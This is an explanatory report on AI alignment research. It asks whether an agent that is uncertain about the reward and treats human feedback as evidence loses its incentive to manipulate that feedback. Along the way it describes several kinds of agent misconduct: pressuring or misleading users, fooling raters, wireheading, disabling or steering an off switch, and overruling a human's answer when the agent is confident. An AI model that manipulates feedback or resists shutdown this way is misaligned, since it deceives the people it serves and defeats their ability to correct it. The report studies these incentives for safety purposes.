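# Whether uncertainty about the true reward removes an AI agent's incentive to manipulate human feedback

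## The claim, and what counts as manipulating feedback

Reward learning is a branch of AI research in which a system works out what people want from what they say and do, instead of following a goal that a programmer wrote in advance. For example, an assistant is booking a weekend away for a user who wants either the seaside or the mountains, but it doesn't know which. Good seaside rooms are plentiful this month, while the mountain rooms are few and rather poor, so a wish for the seaside would be easier to satisfy. The assistant can ask her plainly which she prefers, or it can press her to choose the seaside by bringing up the sea three times, describing the mountain road as dangerous, and wording the question so that nearly anyone would answer "seaside".

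Whether an AI agent has any reason to pressure a person for a particular answer depends on how its designers built it to treat that answer. This report examines the claim that an agent has no incentive to corrupt human feedback, and good reason to accept correction, if it is uncertain what the human wants and treats the feedback as evidence about it. Feedback here means any human signal the agent can learn from, such as an answer, a rating, a choice, a correction or a press of the off switch.

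The claim comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, whose doctorate he co-supervised, and their colleagues. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell argues that an agent that tampers with its source of information about human preferences can only make itself worse off. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, makes responsiveness to uncertainty about a person's unobserved goal one of the three parts of his thesis. But *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* warns that once a human takes part in the learning process, an agent could manipulate what it learns by manipulating the human. The two sides disagree largely because they make different assumptions about the agent and have different acts in mind.

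### Reward, belief and observation

A reward function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. In the booking case, the true reward scores rooms by what the traveller wants, and the agent has to maximise it without being told what it is. Suppose the best seaside room is worth 10 if she wants the sea, the best mountain room is worth 6 if she wants the mountains, and a room in the wrong place is worth 0. A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in every situation, given what it has observed so far. Two examples are "ask plainly, then book what she says" and "press her, then book the seaside".

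Before she speaks, the agent assigns a probability of 50 per cent to the sea and 50 per cent to the mountains. These probabilities over the possible rewards are its prior. After she answers, the agent revises them to get its posterior. To do this, it needs an observation model (also called the likelihood), which is an assumption about how likely each answer is under each possible true reward. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the likelihood of the answer she gave, and rescales the results so that they sum to one.

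A common observation model is the Boltzmann-rational human, who picks better options more often but not always. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use it to bring many kinds of feedback under one formula:

P(option) = exp(β × reward of that option) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all options

The parameter β sets how reliably the person chooses well. With β at 0.2, a traveller who wants the sea says "seaside" about 88 per cent of the time, and one who wants the mountains says it about 23 per cent of the time. If a traveller says "seaside", the agent's probability that she wants the sea rises from 50 per cent to 0.88 ÷ (0.88 + 0.23), or about 79 per cent. With β at 1, it would rise above 99 per cent. With β at 0, she is equally likely to give either answer, so the agent learns nothing from what she says.

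The observation model also has to cover the agent's own conduct. If the agent's pressing works so well that every traveller says "seaside", the likelihood of that answer is 1 under both hypotheses. The posterior then stays at 50 per cent, and the agent should give the answer no weight, even though it is the same word as before. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the related point that how far one human action moves the agent's beliefs depends on the human's entire policy, including what she would have done had she wanted something else.

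### Feedback as score and feedback as evidence

Suppose the company that runs the assistant scores each booking by how well it fits the answer the traveller gave. Assume for simplicity that she answers truthfully when the assistant asks her plainly. The assistant then scores 10 half the time and 6 half the time, an average of 8. If it presses her, she always says "seaside", it books the seaside, and it scores 10 every time, two points more than the average from asking plainly. But half of the travellers wanted the mountains, so the true reward from pressing averages only 5.

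When feedback is used as a score, the designers train or build the agent to make the signal itself as favourable as possible. The agent then has a motive to corrupt the signal, without any malice or odd psychology, because a corrupted signal scores higher. The extreme case is wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) attributes the incentive to reinforcement learning in general, the method by which an agent learns to collect as much reward signal as it can. Russell traces the problem to the formal theory's assumption that the reward signal comes from outside the agent's environment. A human who gives rewards is part of that environment, so the agent can act on her.

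The standard way of training chatbots has a version of this problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, developers fit a reward function to those judgements, and training pushes the model towards answers that the function scores highly. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) point out in *AssistanceZero* that raters can be fooled into approving of unhelpful answers. Training therefore rewards fooling them. Russell similarly writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that the algorithms that select content on social media learn to make their users more predictable in order to get clicks. His source is a magazine article that he co-wrote, so the claim is better taken as an illustration of the incentive than as a measurement of its effects.

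Now suppose the agent treats the same answer as evidence. It gains only from booking a room the traveller wants, and her answer matters because it helps the agent choose. Asking plainly is still worth 8, but pressing is now worth only 5, so the order of the two policies reverses. Pressing leaves the agent at 50 per cent, and it books the seaside because that has the higher average.

| What the agent maximises | Ask plainly | Press for "seaside" |
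|---|---|---|
| Fit between the booking and her answer | 8 | 10 |
| True reward | 8 | 5 |

The reversal still holds when the traveller is not perfectly truthful. With the Boltzmann-rational traveller above, at β = 0.2, asking plainly is worth about 6.7, which is still more than 5. Russell (2017) summarizes the idea on a slide in *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*, where he describes a "reward signal" as a human action that provides information, not reward.

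The line between score and evidence is less clear than the table suggests. Everitt and Hutter also propose an agent that uses the signal to learn what is valuable, but this doesn't remove the incentive to wirehead by itself, so they still constrain its actions. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* raises a deeper difficulty. When people send an agent a large reward to indicate that something in the world pleased them, the agent has to work out what pleased them, and one hypothesis is that it was the sending of the reward. No observation can refute this hypothesis. An agent that gives it enough weight will pursue the signal itself, even though its inference is sound. In the booking case, the designers ruled this problem out beforehand by giving the agent a prior with two hypotheses about holidays and none about the log in which the company records her answers.

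RLHF doesn't fit neatly on either side of the divide. Laidlaw and colleagues present it as something to replace, whereas Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) remark in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that it can be seen as an algorithm for solving the games that Russell's group proposes. Both descriptions are defensible. Developers treat ratings as evidence when they fit the reward function. But if their observation model doesn't allow for the possibility that the AI misled the raters, an answer that fools people counts as a good answer, and from then on the training optimizes a score.

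### The assistance game

The formal setting for the claim is the assistance game, which *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced under the name CIRL. A closely related model by Fern and colleagues had treated the human as part of the environment, whereas CIRL makes her a second player who can choose to teach the agent.

The two players, a human and an agent, share one reward function R(s, a_H, a_A; θ). Here s is the state of the world, a_H and a_A are the actions of the human and the agent, and θ (theta) is a parameter that stands for what the human wants. In the booking case θ has two possible values, sea and mountains. Play runs as follows:

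1. Chance draws a starting state and a value of θ from a probability distribution that both players know. This distribution is the agent's prior.
2. The human sees θ. The agent does not.
3. At each step both players act, each observes what the other did, both receive the same reward, and the world moves to a new state.

The agent aims to maximise the expected sum of these rewards, usually with later ones discounted. The expectation runs over its probabilities for θ, which it updates as it watches the human act. The agent doesn't observe the reward it earns. In the version that Laidlaw and colleagues give, its policy depends only on the history of states and actions, so the game contains no reward signal for the agent to seize. They can therefore say that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, which is a claim about how the game defines success. Their Minecraft experiment shows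 the intended use of feedback. The assistant builds a wall too tall, the human breaks one block off the top, and the assistant infers the right height and removes the remaining extra blocks.

An agent can "share" a human's reward without having the same desires. If it learns that its owner wants coffee in the morning, it should fetch coffee but not want any for itself. The human also doesn't need to be able to write her reward function down. Russell says she "knows" it only in the sense that she acts as if she did, much as people can tell two similar words apart by ear without being able to state the rule.

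Uncertainty affects the assistant's choice in this setup only if it can receive more information. If it could never hear from the traveller, it would compare an average of 5 for the seaside with an average of 3 for the mountains and book the seaside, as it would if it were certain that those were the true values. Russell makes this point himself. The claim therefore depends on the feedback the assistant receives during the game, and any argument about manipulation concerns that feedback.

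### Four acts that people call manipulation

The word "manipulation" covers at least four different things an agent might do to feedback.

One way to manipulate feedback is to falsify the report, so that it no longer matches what the person wants. An agent could edit the log of her answers, forge a rating, or bully her into saying "seaside" when she still prefers the mountains. Russell's argument is strongest in this case. An agent that knows it forged an entry also knows that the entry contains no information about her preferences, so it loses information and gains nothing by forging it. The argument depends on the agent's observation model including that knowledge.

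If an agent changes what a person wants, her report of what she wants is still true. Suppose a week of beach photographs makes a traveller who loved the mountains prefer the sea. She now asks for the sea and means it. If the agent does this to every traveller who doesn't already prefer the sea, a seaside booking is worth 10 by travellers' new tastes and an average of 5 by their old ones. Uncertainty about the reward does not settle which figure counts. Russell's reassuring answer depends on a separate stipulation that the agent must maximise the human's original reward function. The usual definition of an assistance game makes a similar assumption by holding θ fixed, so tastes cannot change in the model. A recent paper by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, relaxes this assumption. It studies a human and an assistant who play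 over many rounds, and lets the preference differ from one round to the next. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell lists among the open problems how to ensure that AI systems have no incentive to change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

An agent can also choose which evidence it receives. The assistant can ask about beaches or hiking, in July or November, and can ask the traveller or her husband. Even if every answer is honest and nobody's tastes change, the choice of question affects what the agent ends up believing. No rule could forbid this outright, because an agent that learns by asking has to ask something. However, a rule of probability called conservation of expected evidence limits what a Bayesian agent can expect to gain by it. The agent can also control what the human sees before she decides. Emmons and colleagues call an act observation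 interference when it gives her less information than an otherwise equivalent act would. They avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the agent's policy can still form well-calibrated beliefs, which are less certain but not systematically wrong.

Finally, the agent can influence what the person does. When she presses the off switch, she gives the agent evidence about her preferences and also stops it. Jeon and colleagues interpret the press as evidence that she preferred "what the agent did up to now, followed by nothing" to "what the agent was about to do". An agent could draw that inference correctly and still be better off if she never pressed the switch. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) prove that an uncertain agent facing a rational human has no incentive to disable the switch. The agent in their game can act at once, propose an action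 and wait for the human's decision, or switch itself off. It cannot try to talk her out of pressing the switch, although they present the game as a simplified model of situations that include deception and coercion.

The pressing in the booking case could be any of these. The traveller may say "seaside" without meaning it, come to mean it, honestly answer a question that left out the hiking trails, or not get round to cancelling the room. An argument against one of these acts may not apply to the others. For example, a proof that the agent gains nothing by forging her answer doesn't show that it gains nothing by changing her taste, choosing the question or keeping her from cancelling.

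## Why an uncertain agent lets itself be switched off

Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep running, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is switched off. Russell's usual example is a robot that cannot fetch the coffee if it is switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built the off-switch game to find out when an agent would not disable its off switch. They conclude that the agent must be unsure how good its plan is and must treat the human's decision to press the switch as evidence about the plan.

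### The game and the result

The agent has a single plan. U is the value of that plan to the human, on a scale where 0 stands for the agent being off. The human knows U, while the agent has only a probability distribution over it. The agent moves first and has the three options already mentioned: it can act at once, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the plan and waiting for the human's decision. Acting at once covers every way of bypassing the human, including disabling the switch. Both players receive the same payoff:

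| Agent's choice | Human presses the switch | Human lets the plan go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Defer | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational human lets the plan go ahead when U is zero or more, and presses the switch when U is negative. Deferring therefore yields U in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, which is max(U, 0). On average it is worth E[max(U, 0)], where E stands for the average over the agent's beliefs. An agent that decides alone has to settle on one option for all cases, and the better of its two options is worth max(E[U], 0). Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. Averaging preserves both inequalities, so

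E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The difference between the two sides is the agent's incentive to defer. Deferring beats acting at once by the expected harm it avoids, which is the probability that U is negative times the average loss in those cases. It beats switching off by the expected benefit it secures, which is the probability that U is positive times the average gain in those cases. The incentive equals the smaller of these two amounts, so it is positive whenever the agent gives some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad. If the agent is sure that the plan does no harm, it expects the human never to switch it off, and acting is worth as much as deferring.

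Russell illustrates the game with an AI assistant deciding whether to book its user an expensive hotel. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, calls the user Alice and the assistant Rob, and works through the numbers. Rob believes that U is equally likely to be anywhere between -40 and 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob proposes the hotel first, there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. Otherwise she declines and the result is 0. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is 8 more than booking at once. This incentive to defer equals the 40 per cent chance of a bad booking multiplied by the average loss of 20.

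Rob has some incentive to defer even when it is confident. If U lies between -10 and 90, Rob is 90 per cent sure that Alice would like the hotel. Booking at once is worth 40 and deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so the incentive has shrunk from 8 to 0.5. It keeps shrinking as Rob learns more.

Alice's answer is useful to Rob only because it depends on U. If a faulty fuse cut Rob's power half the time, whatever the hotel was like, waiting to see whether the fuse held would be worth 5, half of what booking is worth. Rob would do better to bypass the fuse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point using lightning. An agent that models the human as a random part of its surroundings has no reason to wait for her answer.

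### Why an average is not enough

The result is closely related to a theorem about the value of information that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Suppose an agent can look at evidence E before it chooses among a fixed set of actions. If it looks first, it picks the best action for each possible E, and its expected utility is the sum, over all E, of P(E) times the value of the best action given E. Good proved that this sum is never smaller than the value of the best action chosen without looking. In the off-switch game, the evidence is Alice's decision, from which Rob learns whether U is positive or negative.

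As in the booking case, an agent that cannot learn anything more makes the same choices if it replaces its distribution over rewards with the average. Suppose Rob does this while Alice is still available to answer, and treats the hotel as worth exactly 10. Rob is then certain that a rational Alice would approve, so booking and deferring are both worth 10. But if Rob expects Alice to turn down a good hotel 1 per cent of the time, deferring is worth 9.9 and Rob should book without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that an agent that is certain of U finds deferring optimal only if the human is perfectly rational.

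Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, tested this with agents that had to learn the human's utility function from a list of her choices between pairs of options. After estimating the function, the agent recommends a new option. It can then implement the option, defer to her, or leave things as they are. In 1,000 simulated games with 30 noisy choices each, an agent that kept only its best estimate of her utility function never deferred. Agents that kept a distribution over her possible utility functions did defer, and it made little difference how crudely they approximated that distribution.

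A standard neural network trained on preferences gives a single best estimate of the reward. Its designers may be very unsure of that estimate, but their doubts give the agent no reason to defer. The agent itself has to represent the uncertainty and use it when choosing actions.

### A human who makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then drop the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. Their human is Boltzmann-rational, and lets the plan go ahead with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(-βU)). She rarely errs when a lot is at stake, and she comes close to tossing a coin when U is near zero. If the agent's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its incentive to defer is

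Δ = σ² × E[slope] - |μ| × P(correction)

The slope is the rate at which Alice's chance of approving rises as U rises. A correction is a decision by Alice that overrides what Rob would have done alone. The second term is the expected loss from corrections if they were unrelated to U, and the first term is the gain from their tracking U. For a belief with mean 10 and standard deviation 30, which is close to the first hotel case, a fully rational Alice gives Rob an incentive of 11.3 - 3.7 = 7.6. If the standard deviation halves to 15, the incentive falls to 4.8 - 2.5 = 2.3. If Alice answers at random, the slope is zero and only the loss remains. Rob then acts without her when μ is positive and switches itself off when μ is negative.

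The formula therefore balances the agent's uncertainty against the human's unreliability. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the extreme example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows fairly well what it should do, and the toddler can't judge its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch. But applying the same formula becomes a problem when the agent wrongly judges an adult to be unreliable.

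Assuming a normal distribution and a Boltzmann-rational human simplifies the algebra, but neither assumption is essential. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any belief about U and any human whose chance of pressing depends on U, on the grounds that the original assumptions are often unnatural.

People can appear to make mistakes because of how designers ask about their preferences. Benavoli and colleagues consider a person with two goals that are hard to trade off, such as a cheap room and a quiet one. If a questionnaire forces her to choose between a cheap noisy room and an expensive quiet one, she may weigh the goals differently on different days and contradict herself. The agent then mistakes a rational person for an error-prone one, which weakens its reason to defer. Benavoli and colleagues show that the original result returns if she can answer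 that the two rooms are incomparable. Developers who train chatbots on human comparisons usually don't offer that answer.

### Feedback that costs something

The game leaves out the time Alice would spend answering Rob in real life. If she loses 3 units of value by answering, deferring in the first hotel case is worth 15 instead of 18, and Rob should still ask. If she loses more than 8, he should book without asking. In the second case, where Rob is 90 per cent sure, he should book without asking if she loses more than 0.5. Benavoli and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their own model, and add that an agent with no uncertainty never defers once messages are penalised, even to a perfectly rational human. They advise a human who values her role as supervisor not to penalise the agent for sending her messages.

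In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (2022), Freedman and Gleave treat the cost of feedback as one of three assumptions behind the off-switch result, along with the assumptions that the human is rational and that the players meet only once. They show that small changes to any of the three can produce an agent that is no longer corrigible, or willing to accept correction. They suggest that corrigibility may be a matter of degree, and that a nearly corrigible agent might still avoid the worst outcomes.

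The arithmetic partly supports that suggestion. An agent that leans towards acting skips the question only if the expected harm from acting is smaller than the loss from asking. If Rob sees a one in a thousand chance that a plan does 100,000 units of damage, the expected harm is 100, so asking is well worth a loss of 8. But this protection depends on Rob seeing that chance. If Rob puts it at one in a hundred million, the expected harm is 0.001 and Rob won't ask.

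A good assistant should sometimes decide for itself, since a hotel guest doesn't want a message about every towel. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) presents a method in which the agent weighs how informative each question is likely to be against the burden of asking it. This makes the agent more helpful, but it also gives the agent control over when the human gets a say.

Designers could try to strengthen the agent's incentive to defer by making it less certain than its evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this also worsens its decisions. The agent produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. The loss from extra uncertainty grows as the agent has more plans to choose from, because a very unsure agent can't tell which one to propose.

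They also point out that, in their game, Rob can learn about Alice's tastes only from whether she presses the switch. If Rob could learn about them in another way, it might disable the switch, read her old hotel reviews and then decide whether to book. This can beat deferring to Alice if she makes mistakes, but not if she is perfectly rational, because deferring then already earns E[max(U, 0)], the most that any information could yield when the only choices are to book or not to book.

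### An agent that does not trust the answer

Good's theorem applies only to an agent that maximises expected utility, learns for free and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Neth doubts that designers can count on all three conditions. Some decision theories give extra weight to the worst case, and an agent that follows one of them may refuse free information because it could be misleading. Designers might want an agent to be this cautious, since many people are. Exact Bayesian updating also takes too much computation for any realistic agent, so real systems approximate it, and an advanced agent would know that its updating can go wrong. Neth has argued elsewhere that any probability of such a failure, however small, means there is some decision in which the agent does best to refuse free information. That result doesn't establish how often such decisions arise.

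Neth's second objection applies even to a perfect Bayesian. Alice's answer may not match her preferences, because Rob may mishear her or she may be lying or deceiving herself. Let ε be the probability that her answer is wrong, and assume it is the same whatever the hotel is worth to her. Deferring is then worth 18 - 26ε in the first hotel case and 40.5 - 41ε in the second.

| Rob's belief about U | Book at once | Defer, if Alice's answer is always right | Error rate above which deferring no longer pays |
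|---|---|---|---|
| From -40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | about 31% |
| From -10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | about 1.2% |

Neth gives 1.2 per cent, and the same calculation yields 31 per cent for the first case. However small the error rate is, Rob will book without asking if it is confident enough. The two rows suggest that the incentive is robust while the agent is in real doubt, but weak once it is fairly sure.

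The threshold also depends on which mistakes Alice makes. In the second case, a Boltzmann-rational Alice with β at 0.2 answers wrongly about 6 per cent of the time, which is five times Neth's threshold. Deferring to her is still worth about 40.2, slightly more than booking at once, because most of her mistakes concern hotels she only slightly likes or dislikes. Misheard answers and strategic lies may not follow that pattern, so Neth's threshold is a better guide to them.

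Neth also distinguishes deferring, where Rob commits to doing what Alice says, from learning, where Rob hears her answer and then does what it thinks best. Suppose ε is 2 per cent and Alice says no when Rob is only learning. Rob then thinks it about 16 per cent likely that she wanted the hotel. Since a good booking is worth 45 on average and a bad one −5, booking still has an expected value of about 2.8, so Rob books. Rob would book whatever Alice said, so learning is worth 40, the same as not asking, and deferring is worth slightly less. Rob overrules Alice even though it satisfies every assumption of Good's theorem and never turns down free information.

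A defender can reply that Rob is right to overrule her because, on its evidence, her refusal probably wasn't worth obeying. Neth accepts this if Rob's prior is reasonable. But the game was meant to help designers who can't write down the correct reward function, and writing down the correct prior over reward functions is presumably just as hard. With a strange prior, Rob would reason the same way and reach a terrible decision. In an example Neth borrows from Russell, a plan to stop climate change permanently turns the sky orange. A confident agent with slight doubts about human answers would carry out the plan without asking. Carey (2017) makes a related point in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, that programming errors can remove an agent's incentive to obey a shutdown command.

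Neth shows that agents are not guaranteed to defer, but he does not show that they will usually refuse. He argues that the result still matters because one irreversible mistake could be enough, and because misleading signals about preferences are common. The first reason is persuasive, but the second would need an estimate of how confident real agents will be, which Neth does not give.

### What a working switch leaves open

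Some researchers no longer rely on uncertainty alone to keep the switch usable. Benavoli and colleagues give obedience to a shutdown command absolute priority. The agent first compares its options by whether they obey the command, and considers the value of its task only to break ties. A fixed bonus for obedience would not work, because an agent with enough tasks to finish could always gain more by ignoring the command. Absolute priority makes the agent safe to switch off regardless of what it believes about Alice.

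Neither approach protects the judgement of the person at the switch. In the off-switch game, Alice's rule for pressing is fixed before Rob moves, and none of Rob's three options can alter it. A fourth option might let Rob word the proposal so that she always says yes. In the first hotel case, where Alice is reliable, this would lower the value of asking from 18 to 10, because Rob would book the bad hotels along with the good ones. In the second case, where Alice is wrong 2 per cent of the time, her own answers are worth 39.7 and an automatic yes is worth 40. If Rob's designers had made the switch impossible to bypass, Rob would gain 0.3 by steering her answer, even though the switch itself still worked perfectly.

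In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi treats truthfulness as a requirement separate from deference and from keeping the switch accessible. Truthfulness may not be enough, because a truthful proposal could still change what Alice wants. Neth sets this case aside but remarks that an agent could let people switch it off and still have an incentive to make their preferences easier to satisfy.

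## Why a Bayesian agent cannot plan to shift its own beliefs

An agent can word its question so that the traveller always says "seaside", but controlling her answer doesn't necessarily let it control its own later beliefs. If it updates by Bayes' rule and accounts for its wording, its expected posterior equals its prior, whatever it does. This rule, called conservation of expected evidence, is the main mathematical support for the claim that an uncertain agent has no reason to corrupt feedback.

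### The rule and its proof

Let R be the hypothesis that a particular reward is the true one, a an action the agent could take, and e a piece of feedback that might follow. P(e | a) is how likely the agent thinks that feedback is if it takes the action, and P(R | e, a) is its posterior after receiving it. Summing over every possible e,

Σ P(e | a) × P(R | e, a) = Σ P(R and e | a) = P(R | a)

P(R | a) = P(R), provided that the action does not itself change R

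In the first line, multiplying the probability of an answer by the posterior probability of R after that answer gives the probability that R is true and the answer arrives. Exactly one of the possible answers will arrive, so these products add up to the probability of R. The second line is an assumption about the world, and it fails if the action can alter what the person wants.

Suppose the agent gives the sea a probability of 50 per cent, and the traveller answers a plain question correctly 90 per cent of the time. Half the time she says "seaside" and the agent raises the probability to 90 per cent, and the other half she says "mountains" and it lowers the probability to 10 per cent. The average is 50 per cent, the same as before she answered.

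The two movements can differ in size. If the agent starts out 95 per cent sure of the sea, it expects to hear "seaside" 86 per cent of the time, but that answer raises the probability it gives to the sea by only about 4 points. The answer "mountains" is much rarer and lowers that probability by about 27 points. The rise and the fall cancel when each is weighted by how often the agent expects it to occur.

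Asking again doesn't get around the rule. Suppose the agent wants to believe that she prefers the seaside, so it plans to repeat the question whenever her first answer is "mountains", and suppose her errors are independent. Half the time she says "seaside" first, and the agent stops, 90 per cent confident that she prefers the seaside. In 9 per cent of cases she says "mountains" and then "seaside", which cancel out and leave its confidence at 50 per cent. In the other 41 per cent she says "mountains" twice, and its confidence drops to about 1 per cent. Its average confidence across all these cases is still 50 per cent.

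### Older versions of the same idea

The name comes from *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the risks of AI. Yudkowsky proves the result for a single yes-or-no observation and concludes that a true Bayesian can look for evidence to test a theory but not to confirm it.

The mathematics is much older. Probability theorists know the identity as the law of total expectation, or of iterated expectations. They call a quantity a martingale if its expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals its present value. The standard example is a gambler's money in a fair game, but a Bayesian's probability for a fixed hypothesis is also a martingale. The word originally referred to betting systems in eighteenth-century France, such as doubling the stake after every loss. With limited money and time, no such system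 gives the gambler an expected profit from a fair game. Similarly, a Bayesian cannot choose questions whose answers will, on average, raise its confidence in a hypothesis.

Philosophers reached a related principle by asking what a person should think now if she can foresee what she will think later. Bas van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, defends a version he calls the General Reflection Principle, on which a person's present opinion about an event must lie within the range of opinions she thinks she may come to hold. His example is a weather forecaster who announces at six in the evening that the chance of rain is 50 per cent. His own manual for processing the overnight data will bring the figure below 20 per cent by morning, whatever the data are. Something is wrong with his procedures, even if nobody knows yet whether it will rain.

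This principle is weaker than conservation of expected evidence, because it requires only that the present opinion lie within the range of possible later ones, not that it equal their average. It also doesn't assume that people update by Bayes' rule. But it still rules out crude self-deception. If an agent is at 50 per cent and foresees that pressing the traveller will move it to 90 per cent whatever she wants, it violates the principle as the forecaster does, because its present opinion lies outside the range of the later ones it foresees.

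Critics of an earlier version of the principle cited cases like Ulysses, who ties himself to the mast because he knows the sirens' song will change his opinions. He can predict the change because he expects the song to impair his judgement. Similarly, an agent that expects a fault to corrupt its beliefs may be able to predict which way they will move. Conservation of expected evidence holds for changes an agent expects to make by Bayes' rule, so the agent has to be confident that it will update that way. Neth's doubt about the off-switch result, that an advanced agent would know its updating can go wrong, applies here too.

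### What a forced answer is worth

The booking case, now with poorer mountain rooms, shows what the rule implies for an agent's choices. Reward 1 is the true reward if the traveller wants the mountains, and reward 2 is if she wants the sea. Each has a prior of 0.5. Serving the true reward yields 4 if it is reward 1 and 10 if it is reward 2, while serving the wrong one yields 0. The traveller still answers a plain question correctly 90 per cent of the time.

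If the agent asks plainly and hears "seaside", it is 90 per cent sure of the sea. Booking the sea is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If it hears "mountains", booking the mountains is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, while booking the sea anyway would be worth 0.1 × 10 = 1. Each answer comes up half the time, so asking plainly is worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 3.6 = 6.3.

Now suppose the agent presses her so hard that she says "seaside" whatever she wants. The agent knows that it forced the answer, so its posterior stays at 0.5. Its expected reward is then 5 for booking the sea and 2 for booking the mountains, so it would book the sea. It would have expected the same 5 if it had never spoken to her, so it asks plainly instead.

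Pressure can also sway only some people. Suppose that 99 per cent of travellers who want the sea answer "seaside" to a leading question, and so do 60 per cent of those who want the mountains.

| How the agent asks | Chance she says "seaside" | Belief in the sea after "seaside" | Belief in the sea after "mountains" | Average belief in the sea | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 50% | 90% | 10% | 50% | 6.3 |
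| With a leading question | 79.5% | 62% | 2% | 50% | 5.75 |
| With pressure nobody resists | 100% | 50% | (never happens) | 50% | 5 |

The leading question makes "seaside" a more common answer and a correspondingly less convincing one. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the witch trials. Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, wrote in 1631 that accusers treated a wicked life as proof of guilt, and a virtuous life as proof too, on the grounds that witches pretend to be good. Because the accusers counted every possible observation as proof, none of those observations was evidence of guilt.

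Conservation of expected evidence also limits how much the agent in this example can expect to gain from feedback. A Bayesian agent's possible posteriors must average 0.5, so it cannot plan to become certain of the sea and expect a reward of 10, as it would if it could choose its own beliefs. The most it can expect is 7, by learning the truth and receiving 4 half the time and 10 half the time. If it learns nothing, it can expect 5. Every way of asking therefore has an expected reward between 5 and 7, as long as asking doesn't itself reduce the reward or change the agent's options. Irresistible pressure gives an expected reward of 5, because the agent learns nothing from the feedback.

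This result is slightly weaker than the claim requires. The agent strictly prefers asking a plain question to pressing her, but it is indifferent between pressing her and saying nothing. If asking reduced its reward by more than 1.3, the value of the information gained, the agent would not ask. It would then have no reason to press her, but its uncertainty would give it no reason to avoid pressing her either, unless pressing also reduced its reward.

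Everitt and Hutter make the same distinction between a signal and what it means, using a chess-playing agent that has no idea which positions count as wins. The agent can be certain that a subverted sensor will show the top reward of 1 and still believe there is only a 1/n chance that the position truly deserves it, where n is the number of possible rewards. They represent the two judgements with separate probability distributions, and require them to agree only in states where nothing has tampered with the sensor.

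### What the argument assumes

The step from the two-line proof to "the agent asks plainly" uses three assumptions:

1. There is one coherent agent, which uses the same probabilities to predict feedback, to learn from it and to choose what to do.
2. The true reward is fixed before the agent acts.
3. The agent's observation model includes its own tampering.

The first assumption fails if designers attach a capable planner to a simple learning rule that takes every report literally. The planner correctly predicts that pressing always produces "seaside", but the rule still moves the system's belief to 90 per cent each time it receives that word. The planner can therefore expect to shift that belief.

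There is some evidence that language models aren't coherent in this sense. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, contested opinions from an internet forum, and decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. Another model read the reasoning and rated, from 0 to 1, how strongly it supported the claim at each stage. In a Bayesian reasoner, the earlier rating should not predict the change that follows, but when the models reasoned step by step, the relationship was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups. On the opinion questions its average strength was 0.10, so in a single step a model starting at 80 per cent would move up by about 4 points relative to one starting at 40 per cent.

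These ratings describe what the models wrote, which may not match what guides their choices. The study also looked at how models respond to their own reasoning, not to outside evidence. Earlier work by Linlu Qiu and others is more directly relevant, and He and colleagues cite it as showing that language models don't update their beliefs about a user's preferences as Bayes' rule requires over several rounds of conversation. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the martingale condition to the series of answers a model generates to one question. If the condition holds, the model's belief settles towards a limit, which researchers can treat as its final view. Developers therefore can't assume that a model is coherent, but they can test for it.

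The second assumption explains why Yudkowsky limits his conclusion to a "fixed proposition". An agent can easily raise its probability that the traveller will say "seaside" from 50 to 100 per cent by deciding to press her. Conservation of expected evidence doesn't prevent this, because the agent can change her answer. It therefore gives no protection when feedback is a score, since the agent's goal is then the answer itself. The same problem arises with her wishes if the agent can alter them, which an assistance game rules out by holding the reward fixed. If an agent's beach photographs would make every mountain lover prefer the sea, it can plan to become certain, correctly, that the traveller wants the sea.

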